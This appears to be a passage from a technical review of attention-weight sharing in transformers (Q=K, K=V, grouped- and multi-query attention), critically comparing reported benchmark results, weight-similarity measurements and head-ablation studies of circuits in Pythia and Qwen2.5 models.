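The K=V and Q=K models differ by only 1.7% in perplexity, at a single model size, though Kayyam and colleagues call K=V the clear winner. They say that Q=K fails because it breaks the direction of attention, but the same paper argues that the causal mask supplies direction. A stronger, practical argument against Q=K is that it doesn't shrink the cache.

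Their tests on lists of digits give more evidence about the cause. Small models without a causal mask had to reverse a list, swap its two halves, sort it, subtract every digit from 9, or copy it. The table gives accuracy averaged over many configurations, where guessing would score about 0.1.

| Task | MHA | K=V | Q=K | Q=K=V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 0.529 | 0.510 | 0.475 | 0.295 |
| Swap | 0.524 | 0.511 | 0.471 | 0.307 |
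| Sort | 0.753 | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.671 |
| Subtract | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Copy | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Each model trained for only two epochs, so the scores reflect speed of learning as well as ability. Scores on Reverse and Swap fall most when all three matrices are tied. Kayyam and colleagues say this is because a symmetric attention map can't express a directional relation.

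Reversing a list of $n$ digits and swapping its halves both need only a symmetric attention map, so symmetry can't be the obstacle. To reverse the list, position $i$ has to read position $n+1-i$, and that position has to read position $i$. Swapping the halves also pairs up positions that read each other.

Sharing queries and keys makes the score matrix positive semidefinite, so if two paired positions score 1 with each other, the product of their self-scores (each position's score with itself) must be at least 1. At best, each position divides its attention equally between itself and its partner. The attention maps published by Kayyam and colleagues fit this pattern. On the Reverse task, attention in the MHA and K=V models runs along one diagonal, from each position to its mirror image. In the Q=K and Q=K=V models, a second diagonal appears where positions attend to themselves, forming an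 X. The maps show one input per task with the heads averaged, so they illustrate the point but don't prove it.

The X would also explain why Q=K still does fairly well. When a head blends a position's own digit with its partner's, later layers can recover the partner's digit by subtracting the position's own, which the residual stream still carries. With Q=K=V, the vector used to match positions must also contain the digit to be copied, so positions with equal digits attend to each other wherever they are.

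Kayyam and colleagues' remedy, a learned positional term in the score, raised the average accuracy of Q=K over the five tasks from 0.724 to 0.761, just above MHA's 0.758. This doesn't show why Q=K was less accurate without the term, since the term can lower the self-scores as well as add direction.

Kowsher and colleagues provide better evidence, though they set out to save parameters. Their version of BERT, with one matrix $W_S$ and diagonal scalings, has 12.94% fewer weights overall than standard BERT. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the average scores were:

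| Model | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 79.97 |
| Q=K, separate values | 76.37 |
| One matrix with diagonal scalings | 79.92 |

The scores in the third model are still symmetric, because

$$s_{ij} \propto (W_S x_i)^\top D_Q D_K\,(W_S x_j)$$

doesn't change when $i$ and $j$ trade places. What the scalings add is the possibility of negative entries in $D_Q D_K$, which let a token give itself a low or negative score. BERT has no causal mask, so a lack of direction ought to hurt it more than it hurts a text generator. Yet the model with scalings does as well as the standard one, despite tying the values too. Together with the X-shaped maps, this suggests that plain Q=K suffers more from its forced self-scores than from its symmetry.

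Kowsher and colleagues describe how they pre-trained their own model, but it is less clear that the other models in the comparison were trained identically. They also report an average of 79.03 for the design of Courtois and colleagues, which adds a learned matrix between the tied queries and keys, but the individual scores in their table average 79.70. The shared model's advantage over that design is therefore 0.2 points, not 0.9. On the question-answering test SQuAD v1.1, the shared model scored 89.5 and standard BERT scored 90.0. The shared model handled noise in the input embeddings better. At the highest noise level, its accuracy on one inference task was 75.2%, compared with 68.2% for standard BERT. Kowsher and colleagues warn that these results may not carry over to models that generate text, and nobody has shown that diagonal scalings would reverse the 25% loss in the Q=K=V language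 model.

Tying lost little or no accuracy in Kayyam and colleagues' image tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, MHA scored 70.0%, K=V 69.4%, and both Q=K and Q=K=V 71.5%. On the harder TinyImageNet, Q=K=V came first with 38.1% and MHA last with 33.1%, though each design had a single run. Image patches have no reading order, and the task may mostly require attending to similar patches. Overfitting could also have contributed, as it did for Gao and Xu, because the TinyImageNet models were large for a training set of 100,000 images.

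### The cost of sharing KV heads

*GQA* (2023) introduced grouped-query attention and presented it as a compromise, with higher quality than MQA and more speed than MHA. Later comparisons agree that sharing usually changes perplexity only slightly, but disagree on whether it makes it worse. Zadouri and colleagues trained models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, as did O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026). The table gives the change in perplexity relative to MHA, converted from loss where necessary.

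| Study | Parameters | GQA | MQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayyam and colleagues | 300M | +0.7% | +1.5% |
| | 1.2B | +0.5% | +1.1% |
| Zadouri and colleagues | 183M | −0.8% | +1.5% |
| | 433M | −0.4% | +0.7% |
| | 876M | −1.4% | −0.8% |
| | 1.47B | −1.1% | not reported |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 128M | +1.5% | +2.6% |
| | 1.2B | +0.6% | +4.4% |
| | 2.5B | +0.8% | +1.9% |
| | 6.3B | +3.6% | −1.5% |

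GQA beats MHA at every size in one study and loses to it at every size in the other two. O'Neill and colleagues' 6.3B GQA model kept 2 of 32 KV heads and did worse than their MQA model, which kept one. There is no obvious reason a second KV head would make a model worse, so chance or tuning probably contributes several percent to these figures. When the same researchers trained 512M models on texts of 8,192 tokens, all the cache-saving designs beat MHA.

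O'Neill and colleagues also tested their own design, in which all heads in a layer share one key matrix and one value matrix, and each head adds a small low-rank correction to both. This model had the lowest loss at all four sizes and used about half of MHA's cache. A 128M model did slightly worse than MHA with corrections of rank 16 and better with rank 64. Heads of width 128 therefore seem to need some keys and values of their own, but not a full set.

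None of these models reaches 7 billion parameters. The largest with plain K=V has only 1.2 billion.

### Recall and other abilities that perplexity can hide

Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens don't require the model to find a particular item earlier in the text. A model could lose much of its ability to find such items and still predict almost as well on average.

Kayyam and colleagues tested their 1.2B models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, with five worked examples in each prompt. K=V averaged 35.99% and MHA 36.40%, which they take as a sign that the tie preserves capability. Guessing would average 35%, and MQA with K=V fell below that, at 34.38%. K=V and MHA both scored about 26% on HellaSwag, where guessing gets 25%, and about 50% on WinoGrande, where guessing gets 50%. Two models that can barely do a task will score alike whatever their differences, so these benchmarks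 can't show that K=V preserves capability.

The stronger models of O'Neill and colleagues reveal more. After pre-training, the researchers trained them further on instructions, exam questions and school mathematics, and then tested them on science questions, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. At 6.3B, MQA had a lower test loss than MHA (2.304 against 2.319) but a much lower average score:

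| Test, 6.3B models | MHA | GQA | MQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 72.7% | 69.0% | 67.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 53.6% | 48.2% | 47.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 42.7% | 40.9% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 10.6% | 9.9% | 8.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.6% | 13.4% | 4.3% |
| Average | 38.8% | 36.3% | 33.4% |

MQA also scored far below MHA on programming at 2.5B (3.7% against 13.4%) and at 128M (2.4% against 8.8%), so the gap is not limited to one model. O'Neill and colleagues attribute it to precise long-range dependencies. Programming does require copying names exactly, but it also requires much else, and HumanEval's problems are short. Someone who looked only at test loss would have preferred MQA.

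Gao and Xu tried to measure in-context learning directly by putting up to 16 worked examples in the prompt for three classification tasks. Both of their 3B models did worse with one example than with none. On a four-way news task, accuracy fell from 56% to 28.5% with standard attention and from 62.5% to 26% with their design, close to guessing. Gao and Xu acknowledge that neither model had learned to use examples yet, so the changes in accuracy as more examples were added are noise.

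The clearest evidence on recall comes from much smaller models. Sidharth SS tested the cyclic ring, which halves the number of query and key weights by making neighbouring heads share matrices. In the recall task, a two-layer model is given a list of paired symbols, then one symbol from the list, and must output its partner. With four pairs and four heads, both ring and untied models stayed at low accuracy for about 1,500 steps and then improved suddenly. Untied models passed 90% accuracy at step 1,632 on average, and ring models at step 2,171. Both ended between 90% and 95%.

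Part of this delay arises because each matrix in the ring receives one gradient as a query matrix and another as a key matrix. If the two gradients are equally large and unrelated, their sum is $\sqrt2$ times as long as either one, whereas separate matrices would take two full steps. Each matrix then moves at $1/\sqrt2$, or 71%, of the normal rate. The QK product depends on two such matrices, so it grows half as fast. Sidharth SS tested a version that amplifies the weight changes by up to 55% while the two gradients are balanced, and it passed 90% at step 1,867. Gao and Xu describe a similar coupling when one matrix serves as both key and value.

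With more heads, the ring can fail outright. The table shows accuracy after 30,000 steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Heads | Pairs in the list | Untied | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 97% | 8% |
| 16 | 10 | 97% | 7% |
| 32 | 8 | 95% | 38% |
| 32 | 10 | 5% | 64% |

At 32 heads, neither design learns reliably, and the ring's results vary widely between seeds. At 16 heads, the ring never succeeds, while the untied model always does. The ring might still learn the task with much longer training, since every ring head could in principle do so, but 30,000 steps is already nearly fourteen times what it needed in the easier setting.

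The same design performed about as well as the untied model on ordinary tasks, so those tasks would not have revealed its recall failures. The ring and the untied model both classified 90% of news articles correctly, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by less than half a point. In a small character-level language model, the loss was 1.715 for the ring and 1.705 for the untied model, well within the spread between seeds. In one comparison, Sidharth SS widened the ring model's MLPs until it was nearly the same size as the untied model. The widened model's loss was 1.736, so the extra MLP weights didn't help.

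### What the runs leave open about interpretability

None of these experiments measured interpretability. The researchers didn't trace circuits, count the heads that a behaviour depends on, or test whether a description of a head predicts what that head does on new text. Sidharth SS measured when recall appeared but didn't look for the induction heads that might perform it.

The nearest evidence comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who measured how varied the heads' QK products are in their 2.5B models, on a scale where 100% means that all the heads in a layer are equally distinct. MHA scored 98.9%, GQA 95.4% and MQA 86.2%. When they first subtracted the average of the heads' products, MHA scored 94.0% and MQA 91.0%, so MQA's heads are nearly as varied as MHA's once their common part is removed. Every head in an MQA layer has the same key matrix, so all of this variety must come from the queries.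 That fits the idea that sharing moves complexity elsewhere, but the experiment measured the variety of a layer's weights, not whether a person could describe what its heads do.

Most of the pairs above wouldn't allow a fair test of interpretability, because the two models don't perform equally well. Kayyam and colleagues' K=V model predicts worse than its untied counterpart, and O'Neill and colleagues' MQA model matches MHA on loss but not on programming. The best candidates for a fair test are Zadouri and colleagues' 1.47B models with GQA and with half-tied keys. Their perplexities are within 1% of each other, and both average 60.2% on seven benchmarks.

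## Measurements of how close ordinary trained weights come to being tied

Training can make two matrices equal even when they are not tied, so researchers can measure the weights of ordinary models to see whether it pushes them together or apart. If training pushes the two matrices towards the same function, tying them removes a duplicate and leaves an analyst less to explain. If it pushes them apart, a tied model has to express the difference somewhere else or do without it.

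The measurement must not depend on the gauge freedom, because two heads can compute the same thing with matrices that look unrelated. The table shows what to test for each kind of tie, assuming heads of width 64, a residual stream of width 1,024 and no RoPE.

| Tie | A tied head can replace the untied one exactly if | Measure | Value if tied | Value if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q=K | the QK product is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues | symmetry score, plus the signs of the eigenvalues | 2 | about 0 |
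| K=V | keys and values read the same 64 directions | projection kernel | 64 | about 4 |
| One key matrix for several heads | the heads' keys read the same 64 directions | projection kernel | 64 | about 4 |

### How the training objective shapes the QK product

Encoders such as BERT learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, while decoders such as GPT learn to predict the next token. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, argue that this difference leaves a mark on $W_{QK}$. When the token at position $j$ helps to predict the token at position $i$, training adds a multiple of a simple matrix to the product:

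$$\Delta W_{QK} \propto \sum_i \sum_{j \in C_i} \beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j^\top .$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of positions the model may use to predict token $i$, and $\beta_{ij}$ depends on how much position $j$ contributed to the error.

An encoder sometimes uses each of two words to predict the other. Over many texts, the pair therefore adds $\beta_{ij}\,x_i x_j^\top + \beta_{ji}\,x_j x_i^\top$, which is symmetric if the two coefficients are equal. Saponati and colleagues prove that the sum is approximately symmetric. A decoder predicts each token only from earlier ones, so one of the two terms is missing.

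Their symmetry score compares the sizes of the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of the product:

$$s = 2\,\frac{\lVert W_{\text{sym}}\rVert_F^2 - \lVert W_{\text{anti}}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F^2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. By this formula, a symmetric matrix scores 2, an antisymmetric one scores −2 and a large random one scores about 0. For a single pair of perpendicular vectors, the update above scores 2 if the coefficients are equal, 1.6 if one is twice the other, and 0 if one is missing, as in a decoder.

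The directionality score compares rows with columns:

$$d = \frac{\bar r - \bar c}{\bar r + \bar c}.$$

$\bar r$ is the sum of the lengths of the unusually long rows, meaning those more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the average length. $\bar c$ is the same sum for columns. Rows correspond to coordinates of the token that attends, and columns to coordinates of the token it attends to, so a negative score $d$ means that a few coordinates of the attended token have an outsized effect. Saponati and colleagues prove that next-token training tends to produce more long columns than long rows. A tied head always has $d = 0$ because the rows and columns of a symmetric matrix are the same.

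The researchers computed both scores for many released models, including the BERT, ModernBERT, GPT, Llama 3, Phi and Mistral families, as well as vision and audio models. Encoders were consistently more symmetric and less directional than decoders. The researchers also trained 12-layer encoders and decoders from scratch, with both scores starting at zero. Symmetry then grew in the encoder, most strongly in the late layers. The decoder's products stayed far from symmetric, and those in its middle layers became strongly antisymmetric, the opposite of what Q=K would impose.

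A high symmetry score doesn't show that a head is close to Q=K. If $W_K = -W_Q$, the symmetry score is a perfect 2, but no token can give itself a positive attention score, whereas in a tied head no token can give itself a negative one. The symmetry score can also be high when individual heads are not symmetric, because Saponati and colleagues multiply the stacked query and key matrices of a whole layer, which gives the sum of its heads' products. In a cyclic ring of two heads, each head's product is the transpose of the other's, so the sum is perfectly symmetric even if both heads are strongly directional. In models with RoPE, such as Llama 3 and Mistral, the product describes how queries match keys only at a distance of zero.

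### Starting from symmetric products

Saponati and colleagues tested whether symmetry is useful by comparing encoders whose query and key matrices started with a symmetric product to encoders that started with independent random matrices. "Epochs saved" is the share of training that the symmetric model could skip and still match the ordinary model's final loss.

| Layers | Training data | Final loss, ordinary start | Final loss, symmetric start | Epochs saved |
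|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Jigsaw (online comments) | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 | Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 | Red Pajama (mostly web text) | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 | Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 | Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 | Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

Symmetric initialization lowered the final loss in five of the six comparisons, but the benefit shrank with depth. On Wikipedia, it cut the loss by 17% with 4 layers and by 4% with 12 layers.

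During training, encoder products that started symmetric lost some of their symmetry, while those that started at random became more symmetric. The products that started symmetric still ended up the more symmetric of the two. Training therefore seems to favor mostly symmetric products with some directional content, which a hard tie would not allow.

This suggests that Q=K should do little harm in encoders and more in text generators, particularly in their middle layers. In the training experiments, Q=K did hurt a text generator. It also hurt BERT, probably because it prevents a token from having a negative attention score with itself, a constraint the symmetry score doesn't measure.

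### How similar keys and values are

Kayyam and colleagues measured their ordinary language models to explain why K=V does so little harm. They report a cosine similarity of 0.73 between the key and value projection matrices across layers, and effective ranks of 687 and 702 out of 1,024. For a matrix printed as "O", which in context must mean the queries, they report cosine similarities of 0.42 with the keys and 0.31 with the values. They conclude that keys and values are largely redundant and that queries are not.

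They don't explain how they computed the cosine, and they give no figure for random matrices. If they used the obvious method, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers, the result would depend on the arbitrary basis inside each head. Flipping the sign of every query and key weight leaves all attention scores unchanged but would turn a cosine of 0.73 into −0.73. Flipping the signs in half the heads would bring it close to zero.

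Ordinary training would also be unlikely to produce a cosine as high as 0.73. Standard initialisation makes positive and negative weights equally likely, and AdamW treats both signs alike. Each of a layer's 1,024 query-key coordinates is therefore equally likely to end up with either sign, regardless of the values. When the rows of the key and value matrices are multiplied together and summed, these random signs make most of the products cancel. If the rows have similar lengths, the cosine should typically be no more than about 0.03. A value of 0.73 would require either key and value matrices that were linked from the start or a different calculation.

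Kayyam and colleagues may have compared $W_K^\top W_K$ with $W_V^\top W_V$, which sign flips don't affect. But two unrelated random matrices of this size already have a cosine of about 0.5 on that measure, so 0.73 would be much weaker evidence of redundancy.

Effective rank estimates how many directions a matrix makes substantial use of. The effective ranks of 687 and 702 show that keys and values use a similar number of directions, but not that they use the same ones. A random matrix of this size has an effective rank of about 820 by the usual definition, which is based on the entropy of the singular values. Training has therefore concentrated both matrices somewhat, but hardly enough to support the claim in the paper's abstract that attention "operates in a low-rank regime".

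### Comparing subspaces instead of matrices

If a head's keys and values read from the same 64-dimensional subspace, then $W_V = N W_K$ for some invertible $N$, which the output matrix can absorb. The head can then use K=V without changing its output, even if the two original matrices look unrelated.

The projection kernel, which Yamagiwa and colleagues use to compare heads, measures this overlap directly. Let the columns of $U_K$ be 64 perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions the keys read, and let $U_V$ be the same for the values. Then

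$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U_K^\top U_V \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{r=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_r ,$$

where the $\theta_r$ are the angles between the two subspaces when one pairs their directions as closely as possible. A shared direction adds 1 and a perpendicular one adds 0. Changing the basis inside a head leaves the result unchanged, because it doesn't change which directions the head reads.

Two random subspaces overlap a little by chance. Yamagiwa and colleagues compare this to putting red balls in 64 randomly chosen boxes, then blue balls in 64 boxes chosen independently. With 768 boxes, the width of GPT-2 small, about 5.3 boxes would contain both colours on average. The kernel for random subspaces has the same average and usually stays within a few tenths of it, so it can reveal even a small overlap beyond chance.

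In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues compared every type of matrix with every other type across pairs of heads. The overlap between queries and keys differed clearly from chance, but the overlap between keys and values differed only slightly. One head's keys and another head's values therefore seem to read largely unrelated directions. The comparison doesn't separate out the keys and values of the same head, which are the ones that K=V ties. Anyone with the weights of an untied model could calculate the overlap between each head's own keys and values.

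If keys and values turned out to be unrelated within heads too, K=V would remove something the ordinary model uses, and the small loss in performance would mean that models adapt well to the constraint. One of the two explanations Kayyam and colleagues offer is that the keys can take over the values' role when the model is trained with the tie.

The projection kernel also has a weakness, because it weights all 64 directions equally. Keys and values that share their few important directions but differ in many minor ones would score low, even though tying them might do little harm.

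### Overlap between heads

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, pointed out that comparing query and key matrices entry by entry can't show whether heads duplicate each other, because two heads can give identical scores while one head's matrices are rotated versions of the other's. They also say the two heads could read perpendicular subspaces, which is wrong because a rotation inside a head doesn't change which directions it reads. The projection kernel between the two heads would still be 64.

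They looked instead at the product of a layer's stacked query and key matrices in BERT-base, which has 12 heads of width 64. A third of the 768 dimensions captured almost all of the product's energy (the sum of its squared singular values), although the products for individual heads weren't low-rank on average. They concluded that the heads focus on the same subspaces.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Multiplying two unrelated random matrices of the same size already puts about 87% of the energy in the top third of the dimensions. Energy can also concentrate without any overlap. If 4 of the 12 heads had much larger weights than the rest, their 256 dimensions would hold nearly all the energy.

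The training experiments in the same paper are more convincing. Cordonnier and colleagues gave all the heads in a layer one query matrix and one key matrix, with $D$ dimensions in total, and let each head $h$ learn a list of mixing weights $m_{hr}$:

$$s_{ij}^h \propto \sum_{r=1}^{D} m_{hr}\,(a_r^\top x_i)(b_r^\top x_j).$$

The vectors $a_r$ and $b_r$ are rows of the shared query and key matrices. Ordinary attention is the special case in which each head has mixing weights of 1 on its own block of dimensions and 0 elsewhere. The researchers call the general version collaborative attention. They trained English-to-German translation models with eight heads per layer and scored them by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

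| Query-key dimensions per layer | BLEU, ordinary heads | BLEU, shared dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 27.40 | 27.58 |
| 256 | 27.10 | 27.41 |
| 128 | 26.89 | 27.40 |
| 64 | 26.77 | 27.31 |

A model whose collaborative heads shared 128 dimensions did as well as the ordinary model with 512. In a three-layer image classifier, 192 shared dimensions nearly matched 768 ordinary ones (68.0% against 68.1%). Some of the advantage over equally small ordinary models may come from wider heads, because each collaborative head can use all 128 dimensions, while an ordinary model with 128 in total has only 16 per head.

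To test for duplication in ordinary trained models, Cordonnier and colleagues stacked the heads' QK products into a three-dimensional array and factored it into shared dimensions and mixing weights. The factorization is exact if the number of shared dimensions, $D$, is as large as the original total. After further fine-tuning, BERT-base's average GLUE score fell from 83.0 to 82.5 with half the dimensions, 81.7 with a third and 77.6 with a sixth. So a twofold cut mostly removes duplication, but a larger one, such as the fourfold cut made when training from scratch, relies on the model adapting to the constraint from the start of training.

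ALBERT, a version of BERT that uses the same layer weights at every depth, was more sensitive to the reduction. Its average score fell from 85.3 to 77.9 when the researchers halved the dimensions. They suspect that reusing one layer forces its heads to differ more. If so, sharing weights between layers had already removed some of the redundancy between heads.

Later designs mostly took a simpler approach, and GQA, which has no mixing weights, is now "all but ubiquitous" in open models, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026). Yet the heads of an ordinary model are far from interchangeable. In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found an average projection kernel of 7.65 between matrices of the same type in different heads, which is above the 5.3 expected by chance but far below the maximum of 64. Overlap was usually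 higher within a layer, and for queries and keys it increased with depth. GQA therefore probably loses little quality more because models adapt during training than because their heads are duplicates.

Heads with the same function overlap much more, at least in their keys. Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled six heads in GPT-2 small as induction heads. A pair of these had more similar keys than a randomly chosen other pair of heads 99.8% of the time, but more similar values only 71% of the time. These heads may be able to share a key matrix without much loss, but they would probably lose more by sharing a value matrix.

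### Reading heads that overlap

Overlap makes it risky to explain one head at a time. Suppose three induction heads all match on the same record of the previous token. An analyst could describe one of them correctly and still explain only part of how the model predicts "Potter" after "Harry". An edit to that record would affect all three heads. The layout of an ordinary model's weights doesn't reveal this overlap, because each head stores the same information in its own arbitrary basis.

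Collaborative attention shows part of the overlap in a table of mixing weights, which records which heads use which dimensions. With 128 shared dimensions and eight heads, the table has 1,024 entries. Collaborative attention also gives the dimensions a more definite meaning. In an ordinary head, all 64 dimensions have the same mixing weight, so any invertible mixture of them works equally well. If the heads weight every dimension in different proportions, a mixture that works for one head no longer works for another, and the dimensions can only be reordered or rescaled. An analyst could then reasonably ask what a particular dimension of the queries and keys represents.

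Cordonnier and colleagues designed the layer to save weights and didn't try to interpret its dimensions. Nothing in their method encourages a head to use only a few dimensions, so a full description of one head could involve all 128, twice as many as in the original model. The values and outputs stay separate for each head, so the method doesn't reveal any overlap there.

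## Ablation studies of circuits with and without shared key-value heads

Researchers remove attention heads and observe what fails to find out how many heads a behaviour depends on. Weight measurements can reveal that heads overlap, but they can't provide this number. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed heads from models with shared KV heads (grouped-query attention, GQA) and without them (multi-head attention, MHA). Venkatesh concluded that circuits, the sets of components that produce a behaviour, are far more concentrated and stable in GQA than in MHA. If this is right, today's large models, most of which share KV heads, are easier to reverse-engineer than their size suggests.

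### Three tasks in six models

The study compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Layers | Query heads per layer | KV heads per layer | Query heads per KV head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 28 | 4 | 7 |

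Each model did three tasks:

- **Indirect object identification.** The model gets an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives someone a mango, and it has to supply the missing name. The right answer is Mary. Performance is the logit for Mary minus the logit for John, averaged over 500 sentences.
- **Induction.** The model reads random tokens that contain A followed by B, and later A again. Performance is how well it predicts B, over 200 sequences.
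- **Factual recall.** The model completes statements such as "The capital of France is". There are 493 facts with one-token answers, and performance is accuracy. Pythia got sentences to complete, while Qwen2.5 got questions.

Venkatesh ranked the heads in each model and removed them one after another until performance fell by 80%. The number of heads removed is the "heads to 80% damage", and a low number means a concentrated circuit. For factual recall, Venkatesh reports two counts, one on the facts each model knew and one on the facts all three models in its family knew.

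| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object identification | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | >20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts the whole family knew | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts the model itself knew | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two of the Pythia-160M figures can't be evidence of a spread-out circuit. On induction, the model did worse than chance, so there was no ability for ablation to damage. It does have heads that attend like induction heads. The best one Venkatesh found puts 67% of its attention on the right token, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also measures induction heads in this model. On factual recall, the 135 heads removed are nearly all of the model's 144, so either its answers hardly depend on particular heads or the heads were removed in a poor order.

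### What one removal takes out

In Pythia, every head has its own values, so zeroing them silences one head. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, zeroing the values of one KV head silences six query heads, half of those in the layer. Venkatesh describes the method only as ablating each "(layer, head) pair", but judging from the rest of the paper, the Qwen2.5 ablations almost certainly removed whole KV heads.

Venkatesh calls the intervention value zeroing and writes that ablating a KV head removes a whole row of query heads. The lists of top-scoring heads also fit this. For object identification, the top five in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, counting from zero, and heads 6 to 11 all use the same KV head. In the other two Qwen2.5 models, the top five are also neighbours within one group. The top five would be unlikely to be neighbours in all three models unless their scores recorded the same removal.

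*Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026), a code listing from TransformerLens, the library that Venkatesh used, shows that the library stores one set of values per KV head by default and copies it to the query heads later. Zeroing a stored set therefore affects every query head in the group. An optional setting gives each query head its own copy, which the user can change separately.

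Counting the query heads that each removal silences gives a different picture:

| Task | Pythia 160M | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object identification | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Induction | >20 | up to 14 | 22 | up to 36 | 28 | up to 42 |
| Facts the whole family knew | 135 | 7 | 50 | 6 | 93 | 7 |
| Facts the model itself knew | 135 | 7 | 36 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

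On object identification, Pythia now needs fewer heads than Qwen2.5 at every size. On induction, Qwen2.5's advantage may vanish in the two larger pairs. "Up to" is used because some of the removed heads may have belonged to the same group. On factual recall, a large gap remains except for facts that Pythia-6.9B could recall.

These counts could be biased against Qwen2.5, since perhaps only one of the six silenced heads mattered. Removing the query heads one at a time would settle this and is easy to do. Even in GQA, each query head adds its own term to the layer's output. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ablates a head by setting that term to zero, which leaves the other heads in the group unchanged.

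For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the choices look like this:

| Intervention | Effect within the layer |
|---|---|
| Zero one query head's output | 1 of 12 heads writes nothing |
| Zero one query head's own copy of the values | the same |
| Zero one KV head's values | 6 of 12 heads write nothing |
| Zero one KV head's keys | 6 of 12 heads attend evenly to all earlier tokens, but still copy from them |

Removing a KV head affects its whole group by the definition of GQA, so the bottleneck Venkatesh set out to find would exist even with random weights. One could still call the KV head the natural unit in GQA, but treating it as one doesn't shorten the explanation much, because the six query heads still have six query matrices and six output matrices.

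### Damage at layer 0

In each of the 1.5B and 7B models, a single KV head in layer 0 matters most for both object identification and factual recall. Working out who received a mango and recalling the capital of France have little in common except that the model has to process text. Removing the head probably hurts both tasks by damaging text processing in general, since every later layer depends on layer 0's output and the head is one of only two KV heads in that layer (one of four in the 7B model).

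None of the performance measures can distinguish damage to a circuit from damage to the whole model. A model that produces nonsense has near-zero accuracy and no preference between Mary and John, which counts as 100% damage in both tasks. By Venkatesh's figures, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 299 correct facts to about 8. Venkatesh doesn't report the model's loss on ordinary text, which would show whether it could still write English.

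The 1.5B model's odds went from about 4 to 1 for Mary to nearly 3 to 1 for John. John appears twice in the sentence and Mary once, so a damaged model that just repeats frequent words would also prefer John. The reversal therefore doesn't by itself show that the KV head handles names specifically.

As a control, Venkatesh removed a randomly chosen head from a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that zeroing a head does not always ruin the model, but zeroing much of layer 0 still might. Zeroing the other KV head in layer 0 of the 1.5B model would test this.

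The choice of comparison heads can greatly affect the result of an ablation study. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated large groups of heads and measured how much of the benefit from repeated text was lost. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating one group of 443 heads removed 97.1% of the benefit, while ablating the same number from the rest of the model removed only 2.9%. But ablating a random set with the same number of heads in each layer as the original group removed 90.5%. This comparison is imperfect because about half of the random set belonged to the original group, since no fully separate set existed. Still, anyone who saw only the 2.9% result would have been much too confident that the effect was specific to the original group. In GPT-Neo, ablating a random set matched by layer removed 97.1% of the benefit.

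A few heads can also account for most of layer 0's effect in a model without shared KV heads. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) studied OLMo 1B, an MHA model, in which every head has its own keys and values. Removing 5 of the 16 heads in layer 0 raised the loss on an induction task by 1.85, slightly more than removing the whole layer (1.78). Removing five random heads from the same layer raised it by 0.60 on average. The model got only 1% of the answers right before any heads were removed, so this isn't much of an induction circuit.

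The way a head is removed matters too. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write a head's output on a text as an average plus a deviation:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Zeroing the head deletes both its average output and $\delta(x)$, the part that carries information about the text at hand, while replacing its output with the average deletes only $\delta(x)$. Suppose a KV head in layer 0 lets its group write nearly the same vector everywhere, and later layers have come to rely on that vector. Zeroing the head would then badly damage the model's performance even if the head held no information about Mary, John or France. Venkatesh only zeroed heads, so this remains possible.

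Park and colleagues also zeroed heads, as a deliberately harsh test, in mathematical reasoning models built on Qwen2.5. When they removed five to ten heads identified with general-knowledge questions, the 1.5B model's scores fell to zero on all four mathematics and science benchmarks, including one where it had scored 66.2%. The corresponding removal in the 7B model lowered its score on that benchmark only from 81.9% to 79.5%. The smaller model depends on these heads for almost everything, so a test on one task would have made them look like that task's circuit. The 7B result does not fit easily with Venkatesh's single bottleneck, though the two studies used different versions of the model and may not have removed the same heads.

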